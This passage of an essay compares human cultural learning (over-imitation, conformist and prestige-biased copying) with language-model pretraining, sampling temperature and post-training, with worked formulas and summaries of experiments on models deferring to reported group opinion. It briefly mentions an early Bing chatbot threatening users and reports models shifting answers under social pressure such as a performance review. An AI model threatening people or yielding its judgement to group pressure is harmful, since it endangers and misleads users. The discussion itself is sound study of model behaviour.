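The chimpanzees dropped the useless step once they could see that it did nothing, and those that began with the clear box mostly skipped it with the opaque one too. Further tests showed that they knew a tool must touch food to move it and that a transparent barrier blocks the tool. The children kept poking the rod into the top of whichever box they had.

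Horner and Whiten tried to rule out that the children copied only out of politeness. In a pilot study, children had said that the game was about copying, so in the main experiment the demonstrator told the children to do whatever they thought necessary and left the room. Horner and Whiten suspected that the children copied the useless step because they thought it was deliberate. They contrasted their result with an earlier study by Want and Harris, in which three-year-olds left out an irrelevant action when the demonstrator said "Oops" after it. Horner and Whiten's groups were small, and their demonstrator was human, which may have made the children more willing than the chimpanzees to copy.

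Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) called this habit *over-imitation* and tried to stop it. In *The hidden structure of overimitation*, they first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot pointless steps. The experimenter tapped a jar with a feather, unscrewed the lid and took out a toy dinosaur, and he praised children who said the feather was unnecessary. After several such rounds, he took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, largely transparent object, again with a useless step, and left the child alone to get the turtle out. A comparison group of 62 children opened the objects without watching anyone, and few of them touched the useless parts. Compared with this group, children who had watched had 147 times the odds of working the useless part on one object, 22 times on another and 5 times on a third. Those who had been best at spotting silly actions in training copied them just as often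 as the other children.

The experimenter then gave each child a prize and said the study was over. He told the child he was in a hurry and asked them, as a favour, to check that the turtles were back inside. On two of the three objects, the children still copied the useless step about as often as before. On the third they copied it less, but still about four times as often as children who had never watched. Lyons and his co-authors also warned 29 new children that the experimenter might do something "silly and extra" and told them to leave it out, but this made no significant difference.

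Lyons and colleagues concluded that children automatically take an adult's deliberate actions as evidence of how an object works. If so, children should stop copying an action when it could not physically have the supposed effect. The researchers tested this with an object in two halves, with the useless action on one half and the useful action on the other. Children copied the useless action much more often when a connector joined the halves than when a gap separated them. That comparison included 29 children and was only just statistically significant.

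Later experiments fit this explanation poorly. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* used familiar objects that needed hardly any causal reasoning, yet 62 per cent of the children over-imitated at least once, and older children did so more. Children who copied an unnecessary action rated it as more irrational than did children who left it out, so they did not think it was needed. Adults copy useless tool actions even more faithfully than preschool children, as *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* notes. A wish to please cannot fully explain over-imitation either, because *Social Learning in the Real-World* found it in children and adults who did not know that they were in an experiment. That paper considers a third account, "copy-all, refine later", in which people first copy everything and then drop the steps that experience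 shows to be unnecessary.

Over-imitation probably has more than one cause. In all three accounts, though, seeing an action leads the learner to copy it by way of a belief about the box, a wish to do as others do, or a plan that experience can revise.

### One sentence in a training step

Suppose that the training text contains the sentence "Soak the peeled cassava for three days" and that each word is one token. The network tries to predict each word in turn, and the actual word then becomes part of the context for predicting the words after it.

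Take the last word. After "Soak the peeled cassava for three", a half-trained network might give "hours" a probability of 0.5, "days" 0.2, "minutes" 0.2 and everything else 0.1 in total. The word in the text is "days", so the loss at this position is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. The network computes its probabilities from a score zᵢ for each token i:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

The direction in which the loss pushes each score follows from this formula by calculus:

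−∂L/∂zᵢ = yᵢ − pᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 for the token that is in the text and 0 for all others. The push on "days" is therefore 1 − 0.2 = +0.8. The push is −0.5 on "hours", −0.2 on "minutes", and a total of −0.1 on the remaining tokens. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters to move the scores in these directions, so "days" will be a little more likely when a similar sentence appears.

The network's preference for "hours" affected only the size of this correction. If the document continues, the network predicts the next sentence from the writer's words, not from its own guess. Nobody soaked cassava according to that guess, so nobody fell ill from it. The network also could not skip the document or discount it as unreliable. If the writer had put "three hours", the same formula would have pushed the network towards "hours", whether the writer was a toxicologist or a careless blogger. The closest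 thing to choosing whom to learn from happens before training, when engineers decide which documents to include and how often to repeat them.

The network can still learn that toxicologists and careless bloggers recommend different soaking times, because the surrounding words usually differ. This makes it better at writing like either, without making it favor one of them.

The network learns useless steps in the same way. If a thousand recipes include tapping the pot with a feather, the network will learn to include that step, because leaving it out raises the loss. It will do so even if it has learned from other documents that feathers have no effect on cassava. In that respect its output would resemble the children's behaviour more than the chimpanzees', but the resemblance would not come from a belief about the pot or a wish to join in.

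### Whether people imitate because they want to

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks this difference is fundamental. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he writes that pretraining "magically transmutes observations into behavior". When the next letter in the training text is "a", training makes the network more likely to output "a" in that context. People can't turn observations into behavior so directly. When a person watches someone ride a skateboard, their brain predicts sights and sounds, but riding one requires commands to the legs, and no simple rule translates the first into the second.

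Byrnes holds that people imitate because they want to, consciously or not, and that this desire ultimately comes from the brain's reward signals. He points out that you become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. A base model has no such attitude toward the writers it learns from.

Byrnes illustrates the same point with a man named Ahmed, who is queuing for ice cream. An observer without any social instincts would learn that anyone can join the queue, that it takes a few minutes, and that nobody minds. These facts would lead the observer to join only if he already liked ice cream. Most people also have an inborn motive to fit in and follow norms, so they feel some pull to do as others do, or feel sorry for Ahmed if he looks sad. In Byrnes's terms, the observer learns the "is" by watching others, but the "ought" has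 to come from his own drives. Pretraining can produce text that follows norms without such a drive, which is one reason Byrnes worries about future systems that learn mainly from reward.

The over-imitation experiments are compatible with Byrnes's claim that people imitate because they want to, even though children copied useless steps after an adult had asked them not to. Lyons et al. argue that the children automatically acquired a belief about the object and acted on it because they wanted the turtle. If the children instead copied in order to do as others do, that is also a want. Byrnes's claim fits both explanations partly because it allows for unconscious wants, which makes it hard to refute.

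He also estimates that when a language model does something skilful, 99 per cent of the explanation is that people would write the same in similar circumstances. To support this, he supposes that a model's chance of producing a correct proof is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1 per cent after pretraining, 1 per cent after reinforcement learning from human or AI ratings, and 30 per cent after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. He admits that the figures are partly made up. The total improvement is about 49.5 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and pretraining accounts for 47 of them, or 95 per cent, which is close to his estimate.

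But this way of counting credits pretraining mostly for producing intelligible text rather than random characters, whereas a model's values show in which intelligible text it produces. Suppose a base model answers an angry customer politely 30 per cent of the time, and post-training raises this to 99 per cent. On Byrnes's scale the change is half an order of magnitude, or about one per cent of the total, yet it turns an unreliable assistant into a reliably polite one. The example fits Byrnes's description of post-training as favouring some of the patterns that pretraining has already produced. The 99 per cent he credits to pretraining may be a fair estimate of its share in a model's abilities, but it would understate how much post-training can change the model's conduct.

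He also cautions that networks do not always generalise as people do, citing the death threats that an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot made to users. His second reservation is that training text differs from a record of human conduct, because much of it is fiction or raw data.

### Whether imitation is a small thing

Byrnes thinks that people imitate by a different route from language models. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, goes further in *Richard Sutton – Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, an interview with Patel, where he says that imitation is hardly a basic form of learning. He says psychologists have found two basic learning processes in animals, predicting what will happen next and learning to act by trial and error. In his view, *supervised learning*, in which a learner receives examples of the correct output, as a network does in pretraining,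 does not occur in nature. A baby may want to make the sound her mother makes, but nobody shows her what to do with her tongue, so she has to find out by trying. Sutton treats school as a late exception that should not be the starting point for a theory of learning.

Patel raised Henrich's work with Sutton. To live on seals in the Arctic, a hunter must know how to make bait, find the animal and prepare the meat so that it does not poison him. Patel argued that nobody could reason all this out, so the young have to begin by imitating their elders. Sutton agreed, but called imitation "a small thing on top of" trial and error and prediction. He granted that it may be what distinguishes people from many other animals, but he thought that what people share with animals matters more. He said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

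Sutton may be right that imitation adds little to the mechanism of learning, but it can still determine most of what a person does. The explorers who starved in Australia were as good at trial and error as the foragers around them, but they lacked the knowledge those foragers had learned from their elders. Norms depend on what elders pass on even more than foraging does. A child couldn't learn which cousins she may marry through trial and error with the physical world, because the rule exists only in what other people say and do.

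Patel returned to the argument in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He concedes that people do not learn their culture by predicting the next token, and that human imitation is therefore unlike supervised learning in AI. But he does not think people pursue one well-defined reward either, and he suggests that supervised learning may be to human cultural learning what planes are to birds. He also denies that a sharp line separates imitation learning from reinforcement learning. He writes that imitation learning is reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, in which the model guesses the next token and is rewarded according to how well it predicted.

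A short calculation shows how far this is true. Let the network pick a token at random according to its probabilities, and give it a reward of 1 if the token matches the text and 0 if not. Write y for the token in the text and ∇ for the direction in parameter space that increases a quantity fastest. The standard policy-gradient rule of reinforcement learning then gives, on average, the first of these two updates, while pretraining gives the second:

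reward for a match: p(y) ∇ log p(y)

pretraining: ∇ log p(y)

At a single position, the two updates point in the same direction, as Patel's claim implies, but differ in size by the factor p(y). In the cassava example, the network with a reward would guess "days" one time in five and learn nothing from the other four guesses, whereas pretraining supplies the answer every time. If p(y) were one in a million, learning from reward would hardly begin. The two methods also favor different results, since the network earns the most reward by always guessing the most common continuation, while the pretraining loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

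Defining the reward as log p(y), which is closer to Patel's wording, makes the two methods identical, but "reward" is then only another name for the loss. Under either definition, a guess never changes what happens next, which is what Sutton means when he says that predicting tokens is not a goal.

Patel's argument about the order of events is stronger. Evolution, he writes, produced an agent that learns from reward and can choose to imitate, whereas engineers first build a network that only imitates and then train it with rewards. A child already has wants when she first encounters her culture, and they affect which parts of it she takes up. A language model is trained on the culture's text before it has anything like wants, so whatever in it resembles them has to come from the text or from post-training that modifies what the model learned from the text.

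### Whether cultural learning is only individual learning

If Byrnes and Sutton are right about people, the cultural analogy may be part of the analogy with individual learning. Individuals learn from reward. If they also imitate for the sake of reward, then cultural learning is individual learning in which other people are part of the experience, and there are two analogies for training a model instead of three.

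Work by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes gives this objection some support. Henrich and others think that people have genetic adaptations specifically for learning from others. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* explains that Heyes argues people start with much less. On her view, people are sociable and tolerant by nature, have some rough biases in what they attend to, and learn by general processes such as association. The capacity to imitate develops from this start and is a product of cultural evolution. For example, a baby whose mother smiles back at her could come to associate the sight of a smile with the feeling of making one, and later use that association to copy a smile she sees.

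*The Role of Social Reinforcement* takes a related view of norms. Boyd and Richerson counted reinforcement only as a form of individual learning, and a risky one, since a person who learns which mushrooms are poisonous by eating them may die. But other people's approval and disapproval can also act as reward and punishment, with much less risk and better timing. A farmer whose crop fails cannot easily tell whether to blame his technique, the seed, the soil or the weather, but an experienced neighbour can frown while he is still planting. This works only if the two share some interests, since a rival might approve of a bad technique. If approval passes norms on, then cultural learning can use the same process of reinforcement as individual learning.

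The objection may well be right about the process in the brain, but the two analogies still lead to different predictions. Farmers in South America and Africa had the same capacity to learn from taste and illness, but they prepared cassava differently because their neighbours did different things with it. A theory of individual learning could predict this difference only by including what the neighbours knew, which would make it a theory of cultural transmission. Horner and Whiten's box is a similar example on a small scale. Anyone could get the reward by opening the front door, so a learner guided only by the reward had no reason to keep poking the rod into the top.

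Heyes's view also weakens the objection in one respect. If people get their ability to imitate from their culture, then what a person can learn alone already depends on what others have passed on, so individual learning is not more basic than learning from others.

The objection limits what the cultural analogy can borrow from the study of people, but three features of cultural learning do not depend on the signal that drives it. The first is content. A person can learn to soak cassava for three days from her mother's frown or from a cookbook, and a network can learn to recommend it from the gradient of a loss. The second is source. Both kinds of learner get the results of other people's trials, including conclusions they could not have reached alone, and both inherit the source's mistakes. The third is frequency, because both encounter common variants more often than rare ones. Findings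 that rest only on these features should carry over to pretraining.

Motive, choice and feedback depend on the signal. People copy in order to get something, even if only a sense of belonging. They choose whom to copy and find out how others respond. A base model's training text describes many children being scolded, but the model encounters scolding only as content, and it learns to predict the parent's words as readily as the child's. Theories in which people reject a practice because of who holds it therefore cannot be applied directly to a network. A farmer who despises his neighbour may refuse to plant as the neighbour does, but a network trained on the neighbour's diary will get better at describing his methods in his own words.

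## Copying the majority

If six in ten of a child's neighbours greet strangers with a handshake, she may pick up the habit with a probability of exactly 60 per cent, or with a higher probability because most people do it. Cultural evolution theory has a formula for each case, and over time the difference determines whether minority customs survive. The same difference matters for a model trained on the writing of millions of people, which could end up with their whole range of views or with only the most common one.

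### Two formulas

Suppose that a population has two cultural variants, A and B, and that a share p of its members hold A. Under *unbiased transmission*, each newcomer in effect copies somebody at random, so the share in the next generation, p′, stays the same:

p′ = p

Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, count copying one's mother as unbiased too. Under *conformist transmission*, newcomers adopt the majority variant more often than its share of the population:

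p′ = p + D·p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

D measures the strength of conformity, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The formula comes from a model in which each newcomer observes three people at random. If all three do the same thing, she does it too. If they split two to one, an unbiased learner takes the majority variant with probability 2/3, while a conformist takes it with probability 2/3 + D/3. She observes two holders of A and one of B with probability 3p²(1 − p), and the reverse with probability 3p(1 − p)². Adding up the probability of adopting A across all the cases gives the formula. Its last factor, 2p − 1, is positive when A has the majority and negative when B has it, so conformity makes the more common variant gain.

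With D at 1, a variant held by 60 per cent of people rises to 64.8 per cent in one generation, close to the 65 per cent in Henrich and Boyd's illustration, and passes 99 per cent by the sixth. Under unbiased transmission it would stay at 60 per cent.

Most choices have more than two options. Denton, Liberman and Feldman (2022), in *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity*, extend the three-person model to any number of variants:

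pᵢ′ = pᵢ + D·pᵢ(pᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ²)

A variant now grows if its share exceeds the sum of the squared shares of all variants. If three variants have shares of 40, 30 and 30 per cent, that sum is 0.34, so the 40 per cent variant grows even though most people have one of the others.

### Why following the majority can pay

Henrich and Boyd asked when natural selection would favour conforming to the majority. They started from the fact that people also learn for themselves, though not reliably. If individual learning is better than guesswork, the better behaviour will usually be more common, so the majority will be a better guide than any one person. If 70 per cent of a group behave in the right way, someone who copies a random member gets it right 70 per cent of the time, while someone who follows the majority of three random members gets it right 78.4 per cent of the time. The advantage reverses when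 most people are wrong. If only 30 per cent behave in the right way, copying a random member succeeds 30 per cent of the time and following the majority of three succeeds 21.6 per cent of the time.

The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby raised this reversal as an objection. Just after the environment changes, the newly useful behaviour is rare, so conformists should be the last to adopt it. Henrich and Boyd tested the objection with 152 simulations, most of them with two subpopulations that exchanged migrants. Individuals inherited their reliance on social learning and their strength of conformity, and both evolved over 300,000 generations. Conformity evolved to nearly full strength when the chance of an environmental change was between 2 and 20 per cent per generation, and it stayed above 80 per cent of its maximum until the chance reached about 40 per cent. Reliance on social learning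 fell much sooner, from 67 to 20 per cent as the chance of a change rose from 2 to 30 per cent, so individuals in unstable environments mostly learned for themselves but still copied the majority when they did copy.

That result depends on individual learning, which moves the majority back towards the right answer after each change. It also depends on a little migration, because without newcomers nearly everyone already behaves correctly and conformity adds little.

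Henrich and Boyd also use conformity to explain why neighbouring peoples stay different. Suppose two groups disagree about the proper bride price, and 5 per cent of each group take their view from the other. Under unbiased transmission, the gap between them shrinks by a tenth every generation (Henrich and Boyd put it at 5 per cent, which counts the change on one side only). Real boundaries often last much longer than this rate implies. In southern Sudan, the Nuer began conquering Dinka land after 1820. More than a century later, many Dinka had taken up Nuer practices, but no Nuer had become Dinka. Conformity would produce this persistence, since newcomers adopt whatever most people around them do. Henrich and Boyd admit that punishing people who break norms could produce it as well.

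### Whether people conform in this sense

There is plenty of evidence that people copy others, but much less that they copy the majority disproportionately. In *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016) point out that researchers often report "conformity" when individuals merely end up doing what most others do, which also results from random copying. To show conformist transmission, an experiment must find, for example, that people adopt a variant held by 60 per cent of the group more than 60 per cent of the time.

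Some laboratory experiments do find this. Denton and colleagues describe one in which participants judged whether two rotated shapes were the same, and moved towards the answers of others. In another, children judged which of two arrays had more dots. Older children conformed, but young children went against the choices of others. A third asked people to pick the longest of two to six lines, and conformity increased with the number of lines. The experimenters concluded that studies with only two options may have underestimated conformity.

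Acerbi and colleagues doubt that we can learn much about ordinary life from such results. Participants in these experiments could see on a screen how many others had chosen each option, but outside the laboratory people have to notice and remember what others do. Attempts to find conformist transmission in everyday settings have mostly failed. Children also stop following the majority when a smaller group seems to know more, or when the minority's option is worth more.

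Their other criticism is of a common method, in which researchers plot the probability that people adopt a variant against its share of the population and take an S-shaped curve as a sign of conformity. Acerbi and colleagues simulated 100 individuals under ten learning rules, two of which had conformity built in. Two of the other eight also produced a curve closer to an S than to a straight line. In one, everybody copied at random from the same five people, who tended to agree with one another more than the whole population did. In the other, everybody preferred one variant for its own sake. Smaldino and colleagues later reran the simulations under assumptions that Denton and colleagues think may be more realistic. The S-curve disappeared when everybody shared a preference and became faint when everybody copied the same few people. Conformity thus remains the most likely cause of a strong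 S-curve, but a weaker one can arise without any conformists.

### What the prediction loss favours

For pretraining, the question has a clear mathematical answer. Take a point in a certain kind of document where 70 per cent of the texts continue with A and 30 per cent with B. If the model gives A the probability p, its average loss there is:

L(p) = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.7, a model that matches this frequency has a loss of 0.611 nats. A conformist model that raised A to 0.9 would have a loss of 0.765, which is worse than the 0.693 of a model that gave each answer a probability of one half. The conformist model's loss would be slightly lower on the 70% of texts that say A, but much higher on the 30% that say B.

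Training reaches this point through the push on each score, which is the difference between what the text contains and what the model predicted. Averaged over many documents, the push on A is 0.7 minus the probability the model gives A. It raises that probability when it is below 0.7, lowers it when it is above 0.7, and is zero when it equals 0.7. The unbiased copier, whose p′ equals p, therefore has the lowest loss. A real network only approximates this copier, since it has limited capacity and may see a given situation too rarely to learn the proportions.

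The model learns how often each view appears in text, rather than how many people hold it. A blogger who posts every day counts as much as hundreds of people who each post once, and a much-copied press release counts each time it appears unless engineers remove the duplicates. This resembles the simulation in which everybody copied the same five people. If a few prolific writers produce most of the text on a subject, a model that copies the text in exact proportion may still express a narrower range of views than the population holds.

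Because the network can distinguish kinds of writer, such as the toxicologists and the careless bloggers, it matches the proportions separately for each. A base model therefore keeps minority customs that a population that copied without bias would gradually lose through mixing. When the prompt doesn't indicate a community, the model matches the proportions in the training text as a whole.

### Temperature as conformity

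A finished model produces text by drawing tokens from its probabilities, and the people who run it can change how it draws them. The usual control is the *temperature*, T. The program divides every token's score by T before it turns the scores into probabilities. At T = 1 nothing changes. Below 1, likely tokens become likelier, and as T approaches 0 the model always picks its favourite. For a choice between two answers, the probability p becomes:

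p′ = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

At T = 0.5, an answer's probability rises from 0.6 to 0.692, so the rule is conformist. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* (Kunst and Mesoudi, 2024), a review of how migrants and their hosts change one another's customs, uses the same expression for conformity, with an exponent f in place of 1/T. Unbiased copying, where f = 1, corresponds to a temperature of 1.

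Temperature sampling also comes close to Henrich and Boyd's formula. The comparison is algebra and not a published finding. It assumes a choice between two one-word answers and a *calibrated* model, meaning one whose probabilities match the frequencies in its text. Lowering the temperature multiplies the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1/T. When p is near one half, the log-odds are about 2(2p − 1), and a small change in them moves p by p(1 − p) times that change. Putting these together gives:

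p′ ≈ p + 2(1/T − 1)·p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is the conformist formula with D = 2(1/T − 1).

| Temperature | D | 0.6 becomes, by sampling | 0.6 becomes, by the formula | 0.9 becomes, by sampling | 0.9 becomes, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0.920 | 0.916 |
| 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.958 | 0.962 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.692 | 0.696 | 0.988 | above 1 |

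The three-person model matches mild sharpening well but does not match low temperatures. D cannot exceed 1, which corresponds to a temperature of two thirds, and lower temperatures sharpen more than taking the majority of three people does. At T = 0.5, a probability of 0.6 rises to 0.692, which is between the results of following the majority of five people (0.683) and of seven (0.710).

So a model can learn as an unbiased copier, but its output can still be conformist if it is sampled at a low temperature. Whether that helps depends on the condition that Henrich and Boyd identified. Most writers who mention the capital of Peru get it right, so a model at low temperature is more reliable on such questions than a single random writer. Where the evidence has recently changed, most of the training text still gives the old advice, and a model at low temperature will repeat it more often than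 its sources do. Tooby's objection is stronger here than in the simulations, because the training text is fixed and nobody in it relearns the right answer.

The majority that a model copies also differs from the one in the theory. A Nuer child conforms to other Nuer, which keeps the Nuer distinct from the Dinka. A model sampled at low temperature, with no information about who is asking, conforms to the majority of its whole training text, so it will give people from both groups the same answer.

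Sharpening can also favour a minority opinion if its holders word it more uniformly, because temperature acts on the probabilities of words. Suppose that 60 per cent of writers hold view A and express it in three equally common ways, while the other 40 per cent hold view B and all express it in the same way. The four wordings each start with a different word and have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. At T = 0.5, view B rises to 57 per cent and becomes the majority answer.

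### Whether post-training narrows the answers

Anyone can turn the temperature back up, but reinforcement learning from ratings changes the model's parameters, and there is reason to expect that it narrows a model's answers even at a temperature of 1. The previous section noted that a learner who earns a reward for each match does best by always giving the most common answer. In practice, engineers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model. If the penalty has weight β, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's average score, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

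Suppose that each rater approves only of the answer that he or she would have given, and that raters divide between A and B as the writers did. The scores of A and B are then p and 1 − p. When the penalty is strong, so that β is large, the new probability of A is approximately:

p′ ≈ p + (1/β)·p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is the same conformist formula, with D = 1/β. The figures here come from algebra and don't describe any particular company's training. When β is 1, an answer given by 60 per cent of writers rises to about 65 per cent. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.1, it rises to about 92 per cent. Raters who vote for their own opinions can therefore turn an unbiased copier into a strong conformist without anyone intending it.

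Raters often agree with one another more than the writers did, because companies choose and instruct them. Their approval then works as a content bias, a preference for a variant because of what it says. The base model in the earlier example answers angry customers politely 30 per cent of the time. If all the raters approve of polite replies and reject rude ones, a β of 0.2 raises that share to over 98 per cent, whereas conformity would have lowered it because polite replies started in the minority. Both processes leave the model with fewer kinds of answer, so a narrow spread alone is not enough to tell which of them was at work. Acerbi and colleagues found the same difficulty with the S-curve.

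In one recent experiment, language models' word choices often varied little. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) gave six models ten sentences with a missing word, in the style of an American college entrance test. One sentence, for example, described a plain-looking soup that was "surprisingly" something. They tested two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled each blank 100 times at a temperature of 1, which does not sharpen the model's probabilities. For 34 of the 60 model-sentence pairs, only one word came up in at least 5 of the 100 replies. Gemini 4 Argon had a second such word for at most two of the ten sentences.

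A hundred diners would probably describe the soup in more ways than that, but Rajasekaran and Vasileiou did not survey people or test base models. Their counts fit the idea that post-training narrows a model's answers, but they don't measure how much of the narrowness comes from post-training. The prompt also asked for the most appropriate word, which invites a single best answer. A direct test would put the same open questions to a base model, its post-trained version and a sample of the people whose writing the model learned from.

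Even then, the comparison would need some care. A person who answers the same question a hundred times will mostly repeat herself, which doesn't make her a conformist. Most of the variety in a population comes from differences between people. If an assistant resembles one member of a culture, a narrow spread of answers is normal, and what matters for its values is which member it resembles. If it stands in for public opinion, for example in a survey or when millions of people ask it for advice, the same narrow spread leaves out everyone who disagrees.

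### Going along with others in a conversation

Language models also change their answers when a prompt reports what others have said. This *in-context conformity* does not change the model's parameters or carry over to a new conversation. Evidence of it therefore shows how a trained model responds to a majority reported in its prompt, but not whether pretraining or post-training copies majorities.

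In the classic study of people, from the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked participants to match the length of a line after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou adapted his design to the sentences with missing words. For each blank, the model chose among four words: its favourite, another candidate and two fillers. It chose 100 times alone, and 100 times each after being told that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all picked whichever of the first two words it had chosen less often. The other candidate was either a word the model had sometimes written itself or a new word whose meaning was near, moderately close to or far from that of the favourite.

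| Word that the others chose, against the model's favourite | Average rise in how often the model chose it, with ten others |
|---|---|
| A word that the model sometimes wrote unprompted | 49 points |
| A new word with nearly the same meaning | 30 points |
| A new word with a moderately close meaning | 24 points |
| A new word with a very different meaning | 0 points |

A single other participant moved the models 22 points towards a word that they already sometimes used. The effect grew with up to five other participants and hardly changed between five and ten. With ten others present, every model shifted towards words that it already used, by between 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

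No model moved by more than 2 points towards a word with a very different meaning. In this respect the models did better than many of Asch's participants, who sometimes agreed that two visibly unequal lines were equal. The experiment mostly measured how a model chooses between words that would all be acceptable, where deferring to others does little harm. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou warn that someone could still lead a model far from its own judgement through a series of small, plausible steps, though they did not test this.

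A unanimous group also cannot reveal conformist transmission in the strict sense. When everyone says B, an unbiased copier says B every time, so a conformist cannot say B more often. Testing for conformity therefore requires a divided group. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Mehdizadeh and Hilbert varied the share of a model's neighbours that disagreed with it. The probability that the model changed its opinion followed an S-shaped curve, with a threshold that differed greatly between models. Conformity could produce this curve, but so could ordinary reasoning from evidence. Each model began with its own opinion, and if a reasoner treated every dissenting neighbour as a small piece of evidence against that opinion, its probability of changing would also rise slowly at first, then quickly.

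Bito and colleagues investigated why models conform. Psychologists distinguish *informational* conformity, in which people follow others because they may know better, from *normative* conformity, in which people want to be accepted or avoid conflict. To separate the two, the experimenters chose a question with no right answer. A model played one of twenty people at a meeting voting on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt stated that the model privately preferred one fruit and that the colleagues it had asked preferred the other. In one version the ballot was secret, and in the other everyone would see each vote. The choice of fruit was the same in both, so any extra conformity in the open ballot should be normative. They ran each condition 120 times and swapped the fruits to cancel out any general preference for one of them.

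Four of the six models followed their colleagues more often in the open ballot: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 and the larger of two Llama 3.1 models, which conformed every time. GPT-5.1 changed little in the open ballot, but it conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review, and more when the prompt added that it would keep working with the same people. None of these changes affected the smaller Llama model. Five of the six also conformed more when the prompt said that the colleagues had seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting, which is an example of informational conformity. Bito and colleagues also found that conformity depended on who the model's colleagues were, a result that belongs with the study of prestige.

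It is less clear whether the two kinds of conformity also differ inside a model. For the larger Llama model, Bito and colleagues compared the changes in internal activity that accompanied a public vote and well-informed colleagues. These changes pointed in different directions in roughly the first 25 layers and became alike only in the last five. Bito and colleagues call the analysis unfinished, and it covers one model.

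These models have no colleagues or performance reviews. The most likely reason for their behaviour is that they learned from text how people behave when others are watching, and then wrote what a person at such a meeting would do. If so, they inherited the tendency to give in to a group from the culture. However, three of the models ran at a temperature of 0, where repeated runs come out almost the same, so 120 runs provide much less evidence than 120 people would. The experiment also tested only one trivial choice, and a model that gives in over fruit may not give in over something that matters.

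Copying a group makes sense only to the extent that its behaviour carries information. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) tested whether language models take this into account, using GPT-4o and Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5. The researchers invented two currencies, the Tenit and the Tana, and told the models that they were worth the same. In the first study, they also told the models that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, and gave similar examples. The models then chose between a sure sum in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 units in one or the other. When the sure sum was also 10, the models took it in the popular currency but not in the other in 37.5 per cent of runs. When it was only 5, half the value of the lottery, they still did so in 17 per cent.

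Favouring a popular currency is not obviously a mistake, because the currency might have some hidden advantage. The second study ruled out this reason by telling the models that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone would choose the larger sum if the two currencies were equally valuable, so this choice doesn't show that people prefer the Tenit itself. The models still favoured the Tenit about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o stated in every reply that people preferred it.

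A third study described an experiment in which people accepted or rejected bets on a coin toss. The people were either loss-averse, giving losses more weight than equal gains, or gave gains more weight. Both models shifted toward the behavior described. Qwen weighed losses 1.74 times as heavily as gains after reading about loss-averse people, and about 0.93 times after reading about the others. Whether the experiment had 43 participants or 10,583 made no significant difference, even though a split of 60 to 40 could easily be chance only in the smaller sample.

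In the last study, the models read scientific papers that described loss aversion as a bias. GPT-4o weighted losses 1.79 times as heavily as gains after reading the abstract of a paper that had found strong loss aversion in people, 1.04 times after one that had found almost none, and 1.09 times without any paper. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that research on biases may make models more biased. But their prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so a model that copied the people in the paper may have been following that instruction. The invented currencies and the sample sizes are better evidence, since those tests had no such instruction.

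The bias also depended on how the experimenters asked. When GPT-4o judged all the bets together instead of one at a time, it copied the people it had read about on only one bet, where gains and losses were equal and copying cost nothing.

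## Copying the prestigious

A conformist considers how many people hold a view and ignores who they are. But most of us would give a doctor's opinion about a rash more weight than other people's. If something in pretraining also gives certain writers more weight, a model could end up reflecting the views of a small minority of the people who wrote its training text.

### Respect, success and force

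In *The evolution of prestige*, Henrich and Gil-White (2001) explain why people pay such close attention to those whom others admire. Their account starts with *success bias*, the tendency to copy whoever does best. A young hunter with this bias copies the man who brings home the most meat. Learners therefore offer skilled people respect and favours in exchange for a chance to watch them up close. Newcomers can then use this respect as a cue for whom to copy. This is *prestige bias*, the tendency to copy people who get respect and attention from others, without checking how skilled they are.

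Using prestige as a cue saves a learner effort when skill is hard to observe. Jiménez and Mesoudi explain in *Prestige-biased social learning* (2019) that what a hunter of large, scattered animals brings home doesn't depend only on his skill. A learner might need to watch for months to find out who hunts best, but she could see in an evening whom the other hunters listen to.

People also defer to those who can hurt them. Henrich and Gil-White call this dominance, and use the word prestige only for deference that people give freely. A villager may obey a violent chief without copying how he fishes.

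Prestige is a useful guide only if it reflects skill, and the evidence on this is mixed. Among the Hadza, men whom others ranked as good hunters had better aim, pulled stronger bows and knew more about animal calls, though their eyesight was no better. Among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, one study found no link between a man's standing and his knowledge of medicinal plants. That study asked villagers to name important men, which Jiménez and Mesoudi think confuses respect with power. They conclude that nobody can yet say convincingly whether prestige and skill are correlated.

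### Whether people copy by reputation

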